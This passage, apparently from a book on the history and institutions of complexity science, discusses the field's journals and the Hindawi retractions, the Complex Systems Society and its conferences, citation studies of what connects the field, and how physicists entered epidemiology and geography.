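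Brown and colleagues did not examine what became of the 322 projects, and proposed a study of publications as a next step. In an article about their work, Carrie Cowan, director for education at the Santa Fe Institute (SFI), said she was heartened that the school was achieving its goal of a collaborative, inspiring culture. Her comment concerns the weeks in Santa Fe, not the years afterwards. SFI also requires participants to fill in surveys before and after the program, according to Complexity Explorer's *SFI Community Expectations*. These surveys can show whether participants enjoyed the program and what they think they learned, but not where they are working ten years later.

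SFI could find out more from its own records. Some people on the school's waiting list never get a place, and they presumably resemble the last people admitted. SFI could compare the two groups after ten years by counting how many in each had published with someone from another discipline, or had a university post. Each year's groups would be small, but the school has run long enough to combine many years.

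## Journals, conferences and the Complex Systems Society

Suppose the physicist, the anthropologist and the two computer scientists from the summer school finish their paper on rumors and have to agree on where to send it. An editor at a physics journal may reply that rumors are not physics. An editor at an anthropology journal would like the subject, but few of the journal's referees could check the equations. The editor of a complexity journal probably knows several people who have reviewed this kind of model, and some of the journal's readers will want to use the model.

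A complexity journal may suit the paper perfectly, but publishing there may not help any of its four authors get a job. The physicist will apply to physics departments, whose hiring committees know the main physics journals by name and may never have seen this one. The anthropologist's department may care most about a book. Computer scientists publish much of their best work in the proceedings of selective conferences rather than in journals.

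### The first two journals

Stephen Wolfram founded *Complex Systems* in 1987. According to its website, it was the first journal in the field. It still appears four times a year and charges no fees to authors or online readers. Its list of topics begins with cellular automata, the grids of simple cells that Wolfram studied, and leans toward mathematics and computing, with less for economists or ecologists.

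The better-known journal is *Complexity*, which members of SFI started with the publisher John Wiley. Li Vigni dates its launch to 1990, citing an SFI bulletin from that year. But the first issue came out in September or October 1995, according to the table of contents *Complexity, Volume 1* in dblp, an online computer science bibliography. Hiroki Sayama, who became chief editor around the beginning of 2020, mentioned "nearly 25 years of history" in a statement carried by STM Publishing, and this also points to 1995. The 1990 bulletin probably announced a plan that took five years to carry out.

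The journal *Complexity* appeared a few months after Horgan's article in *Scientific American*. The first issue opened with short essays, including Murray Gell-Mann's "What is complexity?", and also had book reviews and research papers. The economist Brian Arthur wrote about financial markets and Melanie Mitchell about genetic algorithms. In the third issue, George Cowan told the story of the Santa Fe Institute's founding. In the fourth, the biophysicist Harold Morowitz returned to the question of what "complexity" meant and suggested looking in the dictionary.

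The journal had famous authors but, in Li Vigni's judgment, little success. Several of his interviewees explained that they preferred to publish in established specialist journals with higher impact factors.

A journal's impact factor for a given year is the average number of citations that year to each paper it published in the previous two years. Committees like it because it lets them quickly compare journals they don't read. It also makes it harder for a new interdisciplinary journal to attract good papers. If researchers send their best work elsewhere, the journal gets fewer citations and its impact factor stays low, which gives them a reason to keep doing so.

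### Paper mills

In 2017 *Complexity* moved to Hindawi, an open-access publisher. Anyone can read open-access articles for free, and the authors or their universities usually pay a fee to publish each one. Wiley, which had remained a partner in the journal, bought Hindawi in January 2021.

Hindawi published many special issues, collections on a single topic for which a guest editor finds the papers and chooses the referees. This saves the journal's own editors work, but it lets a dishonest guest editor get almost anything into print. Paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fabricated papers, took advantage of this. According to the *Wiley statement* (2023), they invented or altered researchers' identities as well as the content of the papers. Elisabeth Bik, who investigates scientific fraud, wrote in Science Integrity Digest's *Hindawi's mass retraction of "Special Issues" papers*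 (2023) that the guest editors had either not been paying attention or had perhaps looked away on purpose.

Hindawi announced the first batch of retractions, more than 500 papers, in September 2022, as Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022) reported. Another 1,200 followed in April 2023. By December, Hindawi had retracted over 8,000 papers that year, more than Retraction Watch had ever counted in one year for all publishers together.

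*Complexity* also published at least 140 retraction notices in 2024, according to the bibliography dblp. The retracted papers cover subjects including posture recognition in swimming, museum furniture, the marketing of mobile shopping and the wear of exhaust valves. A few have "complex adaptive system" in the title. Most seem to be of no interest to complexity scientists, so the field probably lost few results it relied on.

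The system of guest editors explains the retractions better than the field's vague boundaries do. An editor whose subject includes ant colonies, cities and stock markets can't easily reject a paper on swimming as off topic, but the first batch of retractions alone came from 16 Hindawi journals, many of them with much narrower subjects.

The damage to honest authors is harder to measure. A young researcher who published a sound paper on epidemics in *Complexity* in 2021 may now have to explain the journal to a hiring committee. When the publisher closed its worst-hit journals in May 2023, it acknowledged the effect on researchers who had published legitimate work. UKSG (2023), a British association of librarians and publishers, passed the statement on to its members. *Complexity* was not among the journals closed, and it kept its chief editor.

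### *Complexity* after the retractions

By mid-2025 Wiley was publishing *Complexity* on its own website. The journal had an acceptance rate of 13 percent and an impact factor of 1.7, down from 2.8 in 2020. An impact factor is an average, so it is a poor guide to how often any single paper is cited. Ten papers would average 1.7 citations if one had 12, five had one each and four had none.

The journal's CiteScore, a rival measure, was 7. CiteScore counts citations over four years to papers from the same four years, so it is usually higher. The 2024 figure also covers papers from 2021, which the 2024 impact factor leaves out. Two of the top three papers on the journal's most-cited list appeared in early 2021, one reviewing artificial intelligence in education and the other on detecting computer intrusions. The third, from 2019, is about 3D printing. None of the three has much to do with complexity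 science, although some newer articles do, such as one from June 2025 on vaccination against monkeypox in networks where some people have far more contacts than others.

The entry for *Complexity* in TU Dresden's research database also gives a citation figure adjusted for how often researchers in each subject cite one another. It was 0.81 for 2024, where about 1 is typical, so *Complexity* is an ordinary journal, somewhat below average.

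The journal has at least 140 retractions but still has one advantage over *Complex Systems*. According to its *About this Journal* page, it is indexed in the Science Citation Index Expanded, the main science index of the Web of Science database. *Complex Systems* is in the same database's Emerging Sources Citation Index, which has lower standards of entry. Some universities count only papers in the main index toward promotion.

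### Why publishers keep starting new ones

Given this record, one might expect publishers to avoid the field. Instead they have started several journals for it since 2019.

| Journal | First volume | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| *Complex Systems* | 1987 | Complex Systems Publications |
| *Complexity* | 1995 | Wiley, with Hindawi from 2017 |
| *Northeast Journal of Complex Systems* | 2019 | Binghamton University's online repository |
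| *Journal of Physics: Complexity* | 2020 | IOP Publishing |
| *npj Complexity* | 2024 | Nature Portfolio |
| *PLOS Complex Systems* | 2024 | Public Library of Science |
| *Complexities* | 2025 | MDPI |

*The path of complexity* (2024), the opening editorial of *npj Complexity* ("npj" stands for "Nature partner journal"), justifies the journal by saying that complexity science often does not fit neatly into the journals of any discipline. Its co-author Laurent Hébert-Dufresne, a professor at the University of Vermont, edits the journal. The publisher had first approached him about a journal of network science. According to the University of Vermont, he didn't think that was needed and argued for one that would create a dialogue among very different disciplines. The first articles, published in April 2024, covered civil unrest, online hate networks and how honeybees gather. Hébert-Dufresne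 (2025) recalled in *npj Complexity* that the journal began publishing in time for NetSci 2024, the main network science conference, which he and his colleagues hosted in Québec.

Prestige has also helped the field spread. Giorgio Parisi shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on complex systems. The editors of *Journal of Physics: Complexity* marked the prize with a 28-page editorial, *Complex systems in the spotlight* (Bianconi and colleagues, 2023), in which each gives a personal view of the field's achievements and prospects. The editors came from many universities, including Northwestern, and from SFI.

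Money probably explains more. Subscription journals depend on libraries, which usually buy what their universities' departments request. A subject without departments has few people to make those requests. When authors pay to publish, the publisher doesn't need library subscriptions. A journal that charged $2,000 per paper and published 150 papers a year would bring in $300,000 without them. The publisher already has the website and staff, so starting another title costs little. An editorial in *Complexities* (Mendes, 2025) announced MDPI's new journal and was published three weeks after submission.

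Fraud has affected these publishers too. Retraction Watch reported that in 2022 IOP planned to retract nearly 500 articles that had probably come from paper mills, and PLOS over 100 from its largest journal because of manipulated peer review. Those papers were in other publications, but *Complexity* shows that a field's journal can also suffer when its publisher lets too many people in.

The new journals have familiar names, which *Complexity* did not in 1995. A biologist on a tenure committee may know nothing about complexity science but will recognize "Nature" and "PLOS", and a physicist will recognize *Journal of Physics*. A familiar name is a weak recommendation, since *npj Complexity* is not *Nature*, but an affiliate who needs to impress a committee of outsiders will still use it.

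Some of the field's journals share editors and board members. Sayama edits *Complexity*, sits on the board of *Complex Systems*, directs Binghamton's complexity center, and founded the *Northeast Journal of Complex Systems* with the physicist Georgi Georgiev, according to their *Editorial Introduction to the Northeast Journal of Complex Systems (NEJCS)* (2019). Hocine Cherifi, a computer scientist at the University of Burgundy, is editor-in-chief of *PLOS Complex Systems*, according to a notice from PLOS, and also sits on the board of *Complex Systems*. If seven journals rely on the same group of editors and referees, an eighth will mostly add to that group's workload.

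### From Turin to the rest of the world

In December 2004 researchers met at the ISI Foundation, a research institute in Turin, for the first European Conference on Complex Systems. There, on December 7, they launched the learned society that became the Complex Systems Society (CSS). Li Vigni describes the organizers as a small group of scientific entrepreneurs, mostly physicists and graduates of polytechnic schools. Two scientific officers of the European Commission helped them, and European programs paid for the conferences that followed.

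SFI had put little effort into a learned society. It had a building, donors and a famous name, and people came to it. The Europeans had small institutes in several countries and one large potential funder, the Commission, so they had more to gain from a body that could represent them all. An Italian physicist told Li Vigni that the conferences became "a place for visibility, a place for real discussion, a place for lobbying". This was somewhat circular, since Commission officials helped to create the group that then lobbied for the Commission's money. The arrangement worked well while the Commission was spending heavily on the field.

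The society became international in 2006, at its conference in Oxford, where the CABDyN center was then active. The conference kept "European" in its name until 2014. In 2015 it met in Tempe, Arizona, under its present name, the Conference on Complex Systems. The society calls this its first "global" edition. Arizona State University organized the meeting with support from SFI, which had helped inspire many of the European institutes that built the conference.

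The Complex Systems Society's conference series probably began in 2004, the date given by the society and by Li Vigni. The Santa Fe Institute's announcement (2015), which calls the Tempe conference the first in North America, dates the series from 2003. The institute may have counted a preparatory meeting or made a mistake, and the society is more likely to know when its own conference began. IMT Lucca's *Prof. Guido Caldarelli Elected New Vice-President and Secretary* (2015) also gives 2004, but in almost the same words as the society's website, so it adds no independent support.

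The Commission's most generous years of funding for complex systems projects ended in 2015, the year the conference went to Arizona, though the timing may be a coincidence. The conference has met every year since, in person or online. Conferences can continue without a generous funder because attendees pay for them.

### How the society runs

A council and an executive committee govern the Complex Systems Society. Guido Caldarelli, a physicist then at the IMT School in Lucca, became vice-president and secretary in 2015 for a three-year term. One of the society's official purposes is to "establish a sense of identity amongst complexity scientists", an aim that a society of physicists would have little need to state.

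Everyone who registers for the 2026 conference also pays for a year's membership in the society, even those who attend only one of the satellites, the smaller meetings on special topics held the same week. For people who registered early, a satellite alone cost from $150 for students to $300 for people outside universities. Bundling gives the society members without a recruiting campaign, but it means the membership figures mostly measure attendance. Somebody who gives one talk and never returns counts as a member for a year, while a researcher who has worked in the field for decades may drop off the list after missing a conference.

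The society also has regional chapters. Its US Northeast Chapter is co-sponsoring the 2026 conference, which runs from October 9 to 16 at Binghamton University and online. The other sponsors are all part of Binghamton, including its complexity center and school of systems science.

A different university hosts the conference each year. The Complex Systems Society's *Annual Conference on Complex Systems* lists the hosts:

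| Year | Place |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Tempe, United States |
| 2016 | Amsterdam, Netherlands |
| 2017 | Cancún, Mexico |
| 2018 | Thessaloniki, Greece |
| 2019 | Singapore |
| 2020 | Online, because of Covid-19 |
| 2021 | Lyon, France, and online |
| 2022 | Palma de Mallorca, Spain |
| 2023 | Salvador, Brazil |
| 2024 | Exeter, United Kingdom |
| 2025 | Siena, Italy |
| 2026 | Binghamton, United States, and online |
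| 2027 | Wrocław, Poland |

Seven of these thirteen conferences are in Europe, four in the Americas and one in Asia. None is in Africa, which also had no complexity institutes on Wolfram's list.

Rotating the conference's location spreads the work and brings the event within reach of people who can't afford long flights. But each year a new group has to learn how to book lecture halls and handle hundreds of abstracts. The society has written a guide for them, called a vademecum, which covers each stage from the first bid to the report after the event, with procedures and examples from past years. The guide is useful because the society has no large permanent office, so the knowledge would otherwise leave with each year's organizers.

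The host university does most of the work of organizing the conference. The Complex Systems Society's *CCS 2026* lists 21 people on the organizing committee, of whom 14 work at Binghamton, including Sayama, one of the two general chairs. The other seven come from nearby universities and from Michigan. So the society depends on centers much as centers depend on departments. A university like Oxford, whose center has faded, would probably find it harder to host the conference now than it did in 2006.

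The society leaves some of the conference work to the organizers of satellite meetings. Anyone could propose a satellite for CCS 2026, but successful applicants had to find speakers, review contributions and maintain a website. In return they got coffee, lunch, publicity and one free one-day registration. The program has twelve satellites, including a two-day symposium in memory of Erik Bollt, the founder of Clarkson's center. Others cover sport, computational social science, and meditation and similar practices.

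The society's conference history lists no attendance figures for Siena in 2025 or any other year, and the Binghamton conference has not yet begun. Attendance would be one of the simplest measures of whether the field is growing, and the society must have the figures because every participant registers.

To give a talk, a researcher submits a one-page abstract with one figure. This low barrier suits people who want to show unfinished work to strangers. Physicists and economists are used to conferences like this and don't expect much credit for them. A computer scientist may instead need a full paper in refereed proceedings, and so will find the trip harder to justify.

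### A manifesto on judging research

The Complex Systems Society can give its members an audience, but it has no say in whether they get tenure. It has tried to change how tenure committees decide. In an undated manifesto, it objects to judging research by the impact factor of the journal that published it. According to the manifesto, this practice pushes researchers toward expensive, prestigious journals, and commercial publishers profit. Researchers in poorer countries often can't pay these journals' fees. The society adds that evaluation is a particular problem for work that crosses disciplines.

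The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which many universities and funders have signed, made a similar complaint more than a decade ago. PLOS's *Journal Information* also rejects the impact factor as a measure of individual articles. But the complaint matters more to complexity scientists than to most people because of the affiliate's position.

Physicists can judge a paper in their own subject by reading it, so they don't need the journal's rank. They may not know whether a colleague's paper on rumors, written with an anthropologist, is any good, which makes them more likely to rely on the journal. If it is a complexity journal with an impact factor of 1.7, that counts against their colleague, however good the paper is.

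The society promises to ignore journal rank in everything it controls, including its awards and peer review. It will also support journals that charge neither authors nor readers, as Wolfram's already does, along with more open refereeing and better ways of evaluating interdisciplinary work. These promises are useful, but they bind only the society, which employs no professors. A prize from the society may strengthen a tenure file a little, but the physics department decides how much it counts.

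The manifesto may also have drawbacks for the affiliate. Committees that stop looking at journals need other evidence, and they may fall back on their own discipline's idea of an important question, which could be worse for the paper on rumors. A few general journals are respected in almost every department, so publishing in one is among the few achievements that both sets of the affiliate's colleagues will accept. Two of the papers that began the boom in network theory appeared in *Nature* in 1998 and *Science* in 1999, and physics and sociology committees already knew the journals' standing.

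That helps only the few people who get into such journals. For everyone else, the most useful item on the society's list is probably the evaluation of interdisciplinary work. Departments usually ask outside experts for letters about tenure candidates. The society could keep a list of senior researchers who can judge both halves of a paper on rumors, and share it with any department that asks. This would help committees read the work, as the manifesto calls for.

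The manifesto criticizes publishers that live on authors' fees, but some of them help to pay for the society's own conference. MDPI, a commercial publisher that charges authors, sponsors most of the 2026 prizes through its journals *Entropy* and *Systems*. The conference program advertises *Entropy*'s place in the leading indexes and its average time to publication of 46 days. The journal *Complexity* sponsors the prize for the best reviewer. Accepting prize money isn't scandalous, and the society hasn't promised to refuse it.

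### Network science and computational social science

Complexity scientists can now choose among several conferences. Network scientists have their own society and an annual meeting, NetSci. Researchers in computational social science, who study human behavior with large data sets and simulations, have an annual meeting called IC2S2. Its twelfth edition brought hundreds of people to Burlington, Vermont, in July 2026, according to the University of Vermont's *SOCKS and the IC2S2 Come to Burlington, VT!* (2026). The next is due in Milan.

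The complexity conference also has a satellite on computational social science, which holds its fourteenth session in 2026. If both series have run annually, the satellite began in 2013 and IC2S2 in 2015, so computational social scientists were meeting under the complexity label before they had IC2S2. This fits Li Vigni's idea of a platform where specialties gain strength before returning to their own work, though it doesn't prove that IC2S2 grew out of the satellite.

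Specialist meetings must draw some participants away from the general one. The physics student from the earlier examples has money for one trip a year. At NetSci almost every talk would be about networks, and more of the audience could judge his work or hire him. At the Conference on Complex Systems he would meet people he would never have looked for, but he might sit through sessions on subjects he can't follow. As he gets closer to the job market, the specialist meeting becomes the safer choice. If enough students reason this way, the general conference will lose the subjects that are doing well and be left with those that have no meeting of their own.

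The Binghamton program doesn't suggest that this has gone very far. Four of the nine prizewinning talks and posters have "network" in the title. Albert-László Barabási, one of the best-known network scientists, co-authored two of the nine, and Adilson Motter of Northwestern co-authored another. Network scientists have their own conference but still send work to this one. The hosts overlap as well. Vermont's complexity institute ran the computational social science meeting in July, and Hébert-Dufresne timed the first issue of a complexity journal for a network science conference.

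The newer societies have probably done complexity scientists more good than harm, even if they have made the Complex Systems Society less important. A network scientist can now get a paper to competent referees more easily and name a specialty that more employers recognize. The Complex Systems Society is no longer the only place where such people can meet, but its conference still lets them hear from researchers in other fields, such as ecology. Attending costs a few hundred dollars in registration and takes a week in October, when their own departments are teaching.

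## What holds the field together, and what it changed in other disciplines

Two people can attend the Conference on Complex Systems every year without ever using each other's research. Grauwin, Beslon and colleagues (2012), in *Complex Systems Science*, compared the reference lists of 141,098 papers to find out what complexity scientists have in common. All seven belonged to the complex systems institutes in Lyon and Paris. Beslon is the former Lyon director who credited cheap computing for the boom in new centers. The team wanted to know whether the field had discovered universal principles, as SFI's founders hoped it would, and concluded that it had not.

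### Comparing reference lists

Nobody keeps a complete list of complexity papers, so Grauwin and colleagues searched a large citation database for more than 40 terms, which came mostly from discussions with scientists at the Lyon institute. Any one of six terms, such as "complex network", was enough to include a paper. The rest, such as "chaos" and "feedback", counted only if the paper also contained a word beginning with "complex". The search returned 215,305 articles in December 2008, and the main analysis covers those published from 2000 to 2008.

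The researchers then linked the papers by bibliographic coupling, which measures how much two reference lists overlap:

*ω* = *s* / √(*m* × *n*)

Here *s* is the number of works that both papers cite, and *m* and *n* are the lengths of their reference lists. The result is 0 if the papers share no references and 1 if their lists are identical.

Suppose the paper on rumors from the summer school cites four works: a study of gossip, a paper on epidemics, a review of network theory and a computing manual. An ecologist's paper on a frog disease cites nine works, including the same review and manual. The papers share two references, so *ω* = 2/√(4 × 9) = 2/6, or about 0.33. If the ecologist had cited 100 works, including the same two, *ω* would be 2/√400 = 0.1. The division adjusts for the lengths of the lists, so that a paper doesn't seem close to many others just because it cites many works.

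A more common method links two papers when later papers cite them together, but it misses papers that nobody has cited yet. Coupling works from the day a paper appears and depends only on what its authors chose to cite.

A program then sorted the papers into groups that shared more references than expected by chance. The first round produced broad fields, such as biology and neural networks, and the second divided most of these into subfields. Theoretical fields were in the middle of the resulting map, and experimental ones, such as materials science, were at the edges. Two theoretical fields, complex networks and self-organized criticality (the theory behind Bak's sandpile), did not divide because their papers center on a few shared references.

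### A manual of computing routines

To see what connects the subfields, Grauwin and colleagues calculated how much of the linkage between them each reference accounts for. Every pair of subfields had the same weight, so the large ones could not dominate. The works with the largest shares were:

| Work | Subject | Share of links between subfields |
|---|---|---|
| *Numerical Recipes* | Ready-made computer routines for standard calculations | 1.25% |
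| Shannon, 1948 | Information theory | 0.61% |
| Metropolis and others, 1953 | Calculating with random samples | 0.51% |
| Nicolis and Prigogine, 1977 | Self-organization | 0.42% |
| Kauffman, 1993 | Self-organization | 0.31% |
| Hebb, 1949 | Psychology and the brain | 0.30% |
| Alberts and others, 1994 | Cell biology textbook | 0.29% |
| Abramowitz and others, 1968 | Handbook of mathematical functions | 0.27% |

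*Numerical Recipes*, a programming manual, did the most to tie the field together. It had about 1,270 citations, which came from subfields across complexity science. The most cited work of the period, a review of network theory by Réka Albert and Albert-László Barabási, had 2,060 but connected only complex networks and self-organized criticality. This is evidence against a general theory of complexity, since one would expect such a theory to produce a central group of theoretical works that most subfields cite.

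The review and Bak's sandpile paper both point to "universal" mechanisms, but most of the people who cited them were theorists. According to Grauwin and colleagues, more than 90 percent of the citations to such papers come from other modelers, though their own endnote gives lower figures of 72 percent from physics for Bak's paper and 80 percent from physics and mathematics for the review.

Self-organization, the formation of large patterns from local interactions, seems to give several subfields a common term rather than a shared theory. The subfields that use the term include ones on swarms, on molecules and on the internal skeleton of cells. No single work is among the ten most cited references of all of them, and each is more closely linked to its home discipline than to the others. Grauwin and colleagues call self-organization a banner. In the 1980s many scientists hoped it would be a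 key to understanding nature in general, and it led to several active lines of research that then developed separately.

The positive finding, that computing holds the field together, is weaker than the negative one. The 20 works that do most to connect subfields account for only about 6.5 percent of the links between them, so most links come from a very large number of minor references. The finding also lacks a comparison group. Physicists, chemists and engineers with no interest in complexity use *Numerical Recipes* too, and a random sample of their papers might look much the same.

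### The trouble with "control"

The search also picked up a lot of ordinary biology. One of the terms was "control", and 116,017 records, more than half of the collection, contained both that word and one beginning with "complex". About 40 percent of the articles were included only because of this combination. A biologist who writes that a protein complex controls cell division is using both words in their normal sense and may have no connection to complexity science.

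Grauwin and colleagues knew this and kept the papers to test how well their method handled irrelevant material. They report that most of these papers fell into a few groups at the edge of the map, such as immunology and the study of cell death, and did not bias the results.

This defense is only partly convincing. Every pair of subfields counts equally, so extra biology subfields give extra weight to whatever biologists cite. That is probably why the top 20 include a method for isolating RNA and the sequence of the human genome. But removing the biology would most likely raise the computing manuals in the ranking, so the main conclusion would still hold. However, the figure of 215,000 papers is a poor guide to how many complexity papers exist.

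### Trading zones

The same study looked at how particular disciplines meet. It used an idea from the historian Peter Galison, who compared scientific disciplines to peoples with different languages. Peoples who want to trade develop a simplified common language, called a pidgin, which sometimes grows into a full language. In science, a trading zone is a small research area in which two disciplines exchange tools or concepts without merging. Occasionally a trading zone grows into a new discipline, as happened with biophysics.

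The clearest case involves DNA chips, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. In the late 1990s, biologists were using them to collect far more data than they could interpret by eye. Computer scientists had neural networks that could sort such data into groups, and a subfield of 628 papers formed around this problem. It contains 2.3 percent of the papers on neural networks but accounts for 46.3 percent of that field's links to biology, about twenty times what its size would suggest.

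Grauwin and colleagues also worked out which group was borrowing from which by checking whether the references two groups shared were more typical of one or the other. The DNA chip researchers borrowed sorting methods from computer science, and biologists then cited the results.

Computational systems biology, which models the workings of the cell, was less successful. It accounted for between 43 and 50 percent of biology's links with each of three theoretical fields, but the citations went mostly one way. The modelers cited biologists to show that their models mattered, while many of the biologists seemed not to know that the models existed. Many experimentalists seemed similarly unaware of papers on complex networks and self-organized criticality. One exception was an introduction to networks that Barabási and the biologist Zoltán Oltvai wrote for biologists in 2004, which received most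 of its citations from biology.

The extra biology papers in the sample probably barely changed the 46.3 percent figure, because a paper on cell death that shares no references with neural network research adds nothing to the numerator or the denominator. A more serious doubt is whether complexity science deserves the credit. The DNA chip papers are in the sample because of their vocabulary. The computer scientists and biologists who wrote them shared a practical problem and could have met without a complexity center.

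### From chaos to climate change

*The evolution of Complexity co-occurring keywords* (Araújo, Abreu and Louçã, 2023) compares the keywords that authors listed alongside "complexity" in papers from 2000–2004 and from 2019–2023. The earlier keywords were often general ideas such as chaos, emergence and self-organization, while the later ones more often belonged to a particular discipline, such as biodiversity in biology, aging in neuroscience and climate change in economics.

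The number of papers with the keyword roughly quadrupled across the seven research areas in the study. The database grew from four million articles to ten million, so the keyword's share rose to about 1.6 times its earlier level. Physics and economics had the largest increases, each more than sixfold.

Some of the apparent shift from talking about complexity to applying it comes from people who were never complexity scientists, because "complexity" is also an ordinary word with several technical uses. In computer science and mathematics, the keyword that most often appeared alongside it was "computational complexity", a separate subject concerned with how much time or memory a calculation needs. An ecologist's "habitat complexity" may mean only that a reef has many crevices. The pattern in sociology is different and more informative. Its later keywords include agent-based modeling and complex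 adaptive systems, so some sociologists do seem to have adopted the field's tools as well as its name.

Economists have been harder to reach. Araújo and colleagues cite a study of 1,302 papers on agent-based models in finance, which found two groups of researchers, one of economists and one of physicists who study markets. Both used the same kind of model on the same subject, but each published in its own journals and mostly cited its own members, so a common tool was not enough to create a trading zone.

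Hiroki Sayama, the director of Binghamton's complexity center, studied the question through the words people use to describe the field. In 2010 he drew a map of its topics by hand, in seven groups, and teachers used it widely. For a new version, described in *Updating the Complex Systems Keyword Diagram Using Collective Feedback* (Sayama, 2025), he asked for suggestions on social media, got more than 130 replies, and added topics from textbooks and websites. He then used a database of scientific publications to score each topic by its prominence in work that mentioned complex systems.

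"Emergence", "self-organization", "chaos" and "agent-based modeling" were among the terms people mentioned most, but none of them reached the top 73 by relevance in the publications. "Evolution", "networks", "scaling" and "robustness" ranked high in both. Yet when Sayama mapped the links between related topics, emergence and self-organization were near the center. This fits the idea of a banner quite well, since such words connect subjects that otherwise have little to do with one another, even if researchers seldom make them the topic of a paper.

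The program found four groups of topics: nonlinear dynamics, computational modeling, networks, and living and social systems. The groups overlapped so much that they were hard to tell apart on the full map. Sayama warns that he chose and checked the keywords and their connections himself, so the map partly reflects his own view of the field. His score also depends on how often a term appears in the literature as a whole, which favors broad words such as "information".

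### A second identity

People in the field describe it much as the citation maps show it. The complexity scientists Li Vigni interviewed tended to call complexity a frame of mind, a philosophy or a perspective, apart from the six out of 115 who still hoped for a discipline. A physicist in Lyon called it a "comfortable umbrella for interdisciplinarity". A French geographer saw it as a totem that brings together people who work on very different things, and added, "I don't feel more complexity scientist than geographer". According to Li Vigni, nearly everyone he interviewed felt the same, and their CVs listed complexity second, third or fourth, if at all.

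People used the label for different purposes. Some physicists passed through the field on their way to another subject. Others stayed in their discipline and used the tools to change how it worked. A computer scientist in Paris said that complexity was where one could have fun, rather than where one got promoted. Some avoided the word. A German biophysicist recalled that a group choosing a project title rejected "complexity" because everyone thought it "too oversold".

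In an earlier history of SFI, Li Vigni treated complexity science as a failed discipline. He calls what survived a "scientific platform", a group of specialties that share a label, tools and meeting places but keep their home disciplines. He compares it to a confederation whose member nations remain independent. People come to the platform to find allies, methods and money, then return to their disciplines with more to offer.

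Li Vigni considered several existing terms and rejected them:

| Term | Meaning | Why it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Interdiscipline | A hybrid of established fields, such as genetic toxicology, that usually works on practical problems | Complexity science draws on many more fields and began as theory |
| Transdiscipline | A discipline in its own right whose tools others use, such as statistics | Complexity science mostly borrows its tools from mathematics, physics and computer science |
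| Studies | Several disciplines working on one subject, usually in the social sciences | The term says little about why the members formed an alliance |

Many of the field's members share the belief that a city, a cell and a market are all networks that process information, and so can be simulated in similar ways. The Paris institute put this belief to practical use by building software that lets modelers from any discipline test their models on a national or international grid of computers. An ecologist and a geographer can use the same system, which costs much less than building one for each.

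Li Vigni's two judgments are compatible. SFI did not get the discipline its founders wanted, and other people made the result into a platform. The new term sets too low a standard, since almost any group that keeps meeting could count as a platform. A stricter test is whether members return to their own disciplines stronger. Li Vigni followed two specialties closely enough to give some idea of whether they do.

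### Physicists who became epidemiologists

Mathematical models of epidemics date from the 1920s. Computational epidemiology, which adds network theory and agent-based simulation, began in the 2000s with a few statistical physicists, including Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani. Their 2001 paper on viruses in networks helped start the boom in complexity institutes. Public health specialists were at first reluctant to accept the physicists as colleagues. By early 2020 there were about twenty teams in Europe and North America, and governments were consulting some of them about Covid-19.

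Li Vigni (2023), in *Les modélisateurs de l’épidémie de la Covid-19*, asked how physicists with no background in public health had gained acceptance in the field. The founders originally argued that researchers can study all networks, natural or human, with the same tools. That justified their change of subject to themselves, but it didn't persuade many doctors. The physicists gained acceptance in four other ways.

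Complexity scientists who worked on epidemics learned the language of epidemiology. They took the risk of publishing forecasts while epidemics were still going on, and enough of the forecasts came true. Good forecasts counted for much more than elegant equations. The scientists also got to know staff at health agencies and ministries, in emergencies such as Ebola and in quiet years when there was only seasonal flu to discuss. Finally, hospitals or health research centers hired some of them as epidemiologists.

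Li Vigni credits the modelers with influencing the decision to impose lockdowns. His example is a newspaper article about Neil Ferguson, who advised the British government. Ferguson had been modeling epidemics since the 1990s, before the network physicists arrived, so his influence is not good evidence of theirs. *Modeling and Predicting Human Infectious Diseases* (Perra and Gonçalves, 2015) credits many subjects for modern epidemiology, from medicine and biology to computer science, and network science is only one of them.

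The pandemic also attracted modelers who had never worked on disease. In April 2020 France's national research center, the CNRS, invited scientists with modeling skills from any field to help. Others worked independently, including CoVprehension, a French group that used simple simulations to answer the public's questions on its website. Two of its members, the economists Juliette Rouchier and Victorien Barbet, argued that the same kind of model can describe the spread of a disease, an opinion or a desire to buy something.

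This is the old argument from universality, and it only enabled the newcomers to explain epidemics and criticize other people's models. The computational epidemiologists had needed another decade of work on actual diseases before governments relied on them. But Li Vigni notes that their teams listed no social scientists, and that their models took little account of how people in different cultures behave.

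Complexity centers probably helped most in the middle of this process. Vespignani, for example, trained in physics in Rome and worked at physics institutes in Trieste and Paris. From 2004 to 2011 he was a professor of informatics at Indiana University and the founding director of its center for complex networks and systems, according to Northeastern University's *Alessandro Vespignani*, which now lists him under public health and health sciences. The 2001 paper came before the Indiana center, so the idea didn't originate there, but the center gave him a base while he was moving from physics to epidemiology.

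The money for the specialized teams came largely from European and American calls for research on current epidemics, and the final acceptance came from health institutions. The field might well have reached the same point from physics and computer science departments alone, though perhaps more slowly. Its connection with complexity science has lasted. In April 2021 a website of the Complex Systems Society announced that Vespignani would speak about near-real-time forecasting at a colloquium of the complexity center at Mexico's national university (Vespignani, 2021, *Computational Epidemiology at the time of COVID-19*).

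### Geographers and their critics

Swedish, French, British and American researchers started quantitative geography earlier, in the 1960s, and took much of their inspiration from physics. From the 1980s they renewed it with tools from complexity science, such as power laws for city sizes and agent-based models of city growth. Unlike the epidemiologists, they already belonged to the discipline they wanted to change.

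Many of their colleagues remained unconvinced. According to Li Vigni, qualitative geographers, who work with interviews, observation and texts, called the digital methods reductionist, useless to theory or empty. His source is an interview with one French quantitative geographer, who was describing his opponents' views. The interview establishes that there was a dispute in France, but not how widespread the criticism was or whether it has softened since 2015.

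The work of Juste Raimbault shows what a geographer can get from a complexity center. He belonged to both a geography laboratory in Paris and the city's complex systems institute. Raimbault (2018), in *Reconciling complexities*, used a model of slime mold, an organism that finds food by growing a network of tubes, to design transport networks. At each step the width of a link moves toward

*f*^*γ* / (1 + *f*^*γ*),

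where *f* is the flow through the link and *γ* sets how strongly the model favors busy routes. With *γ* = 1.8, a link with a flow of 1 tends toward a width of 0.5, and one with a tenth of that flow tends toward about 0.016. Raimbault deleted links narrower than 0.05, so the second would disappear. Lower values of *γ* left more links, which made the network more expensive but faster and harder to disrupt.

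He used the Paris institute's shared software to run 30,000 simulations comparing these networks with two simpler designs. The first was a tree that joined each place to its nearest neighbors, and the slime mold networks usually offered a better compromise between cost and speed. The second joined every place directly to every other, which was fast but always very costly. A geography department would have been unlikely to provide the software or a reason to read about slime mold.

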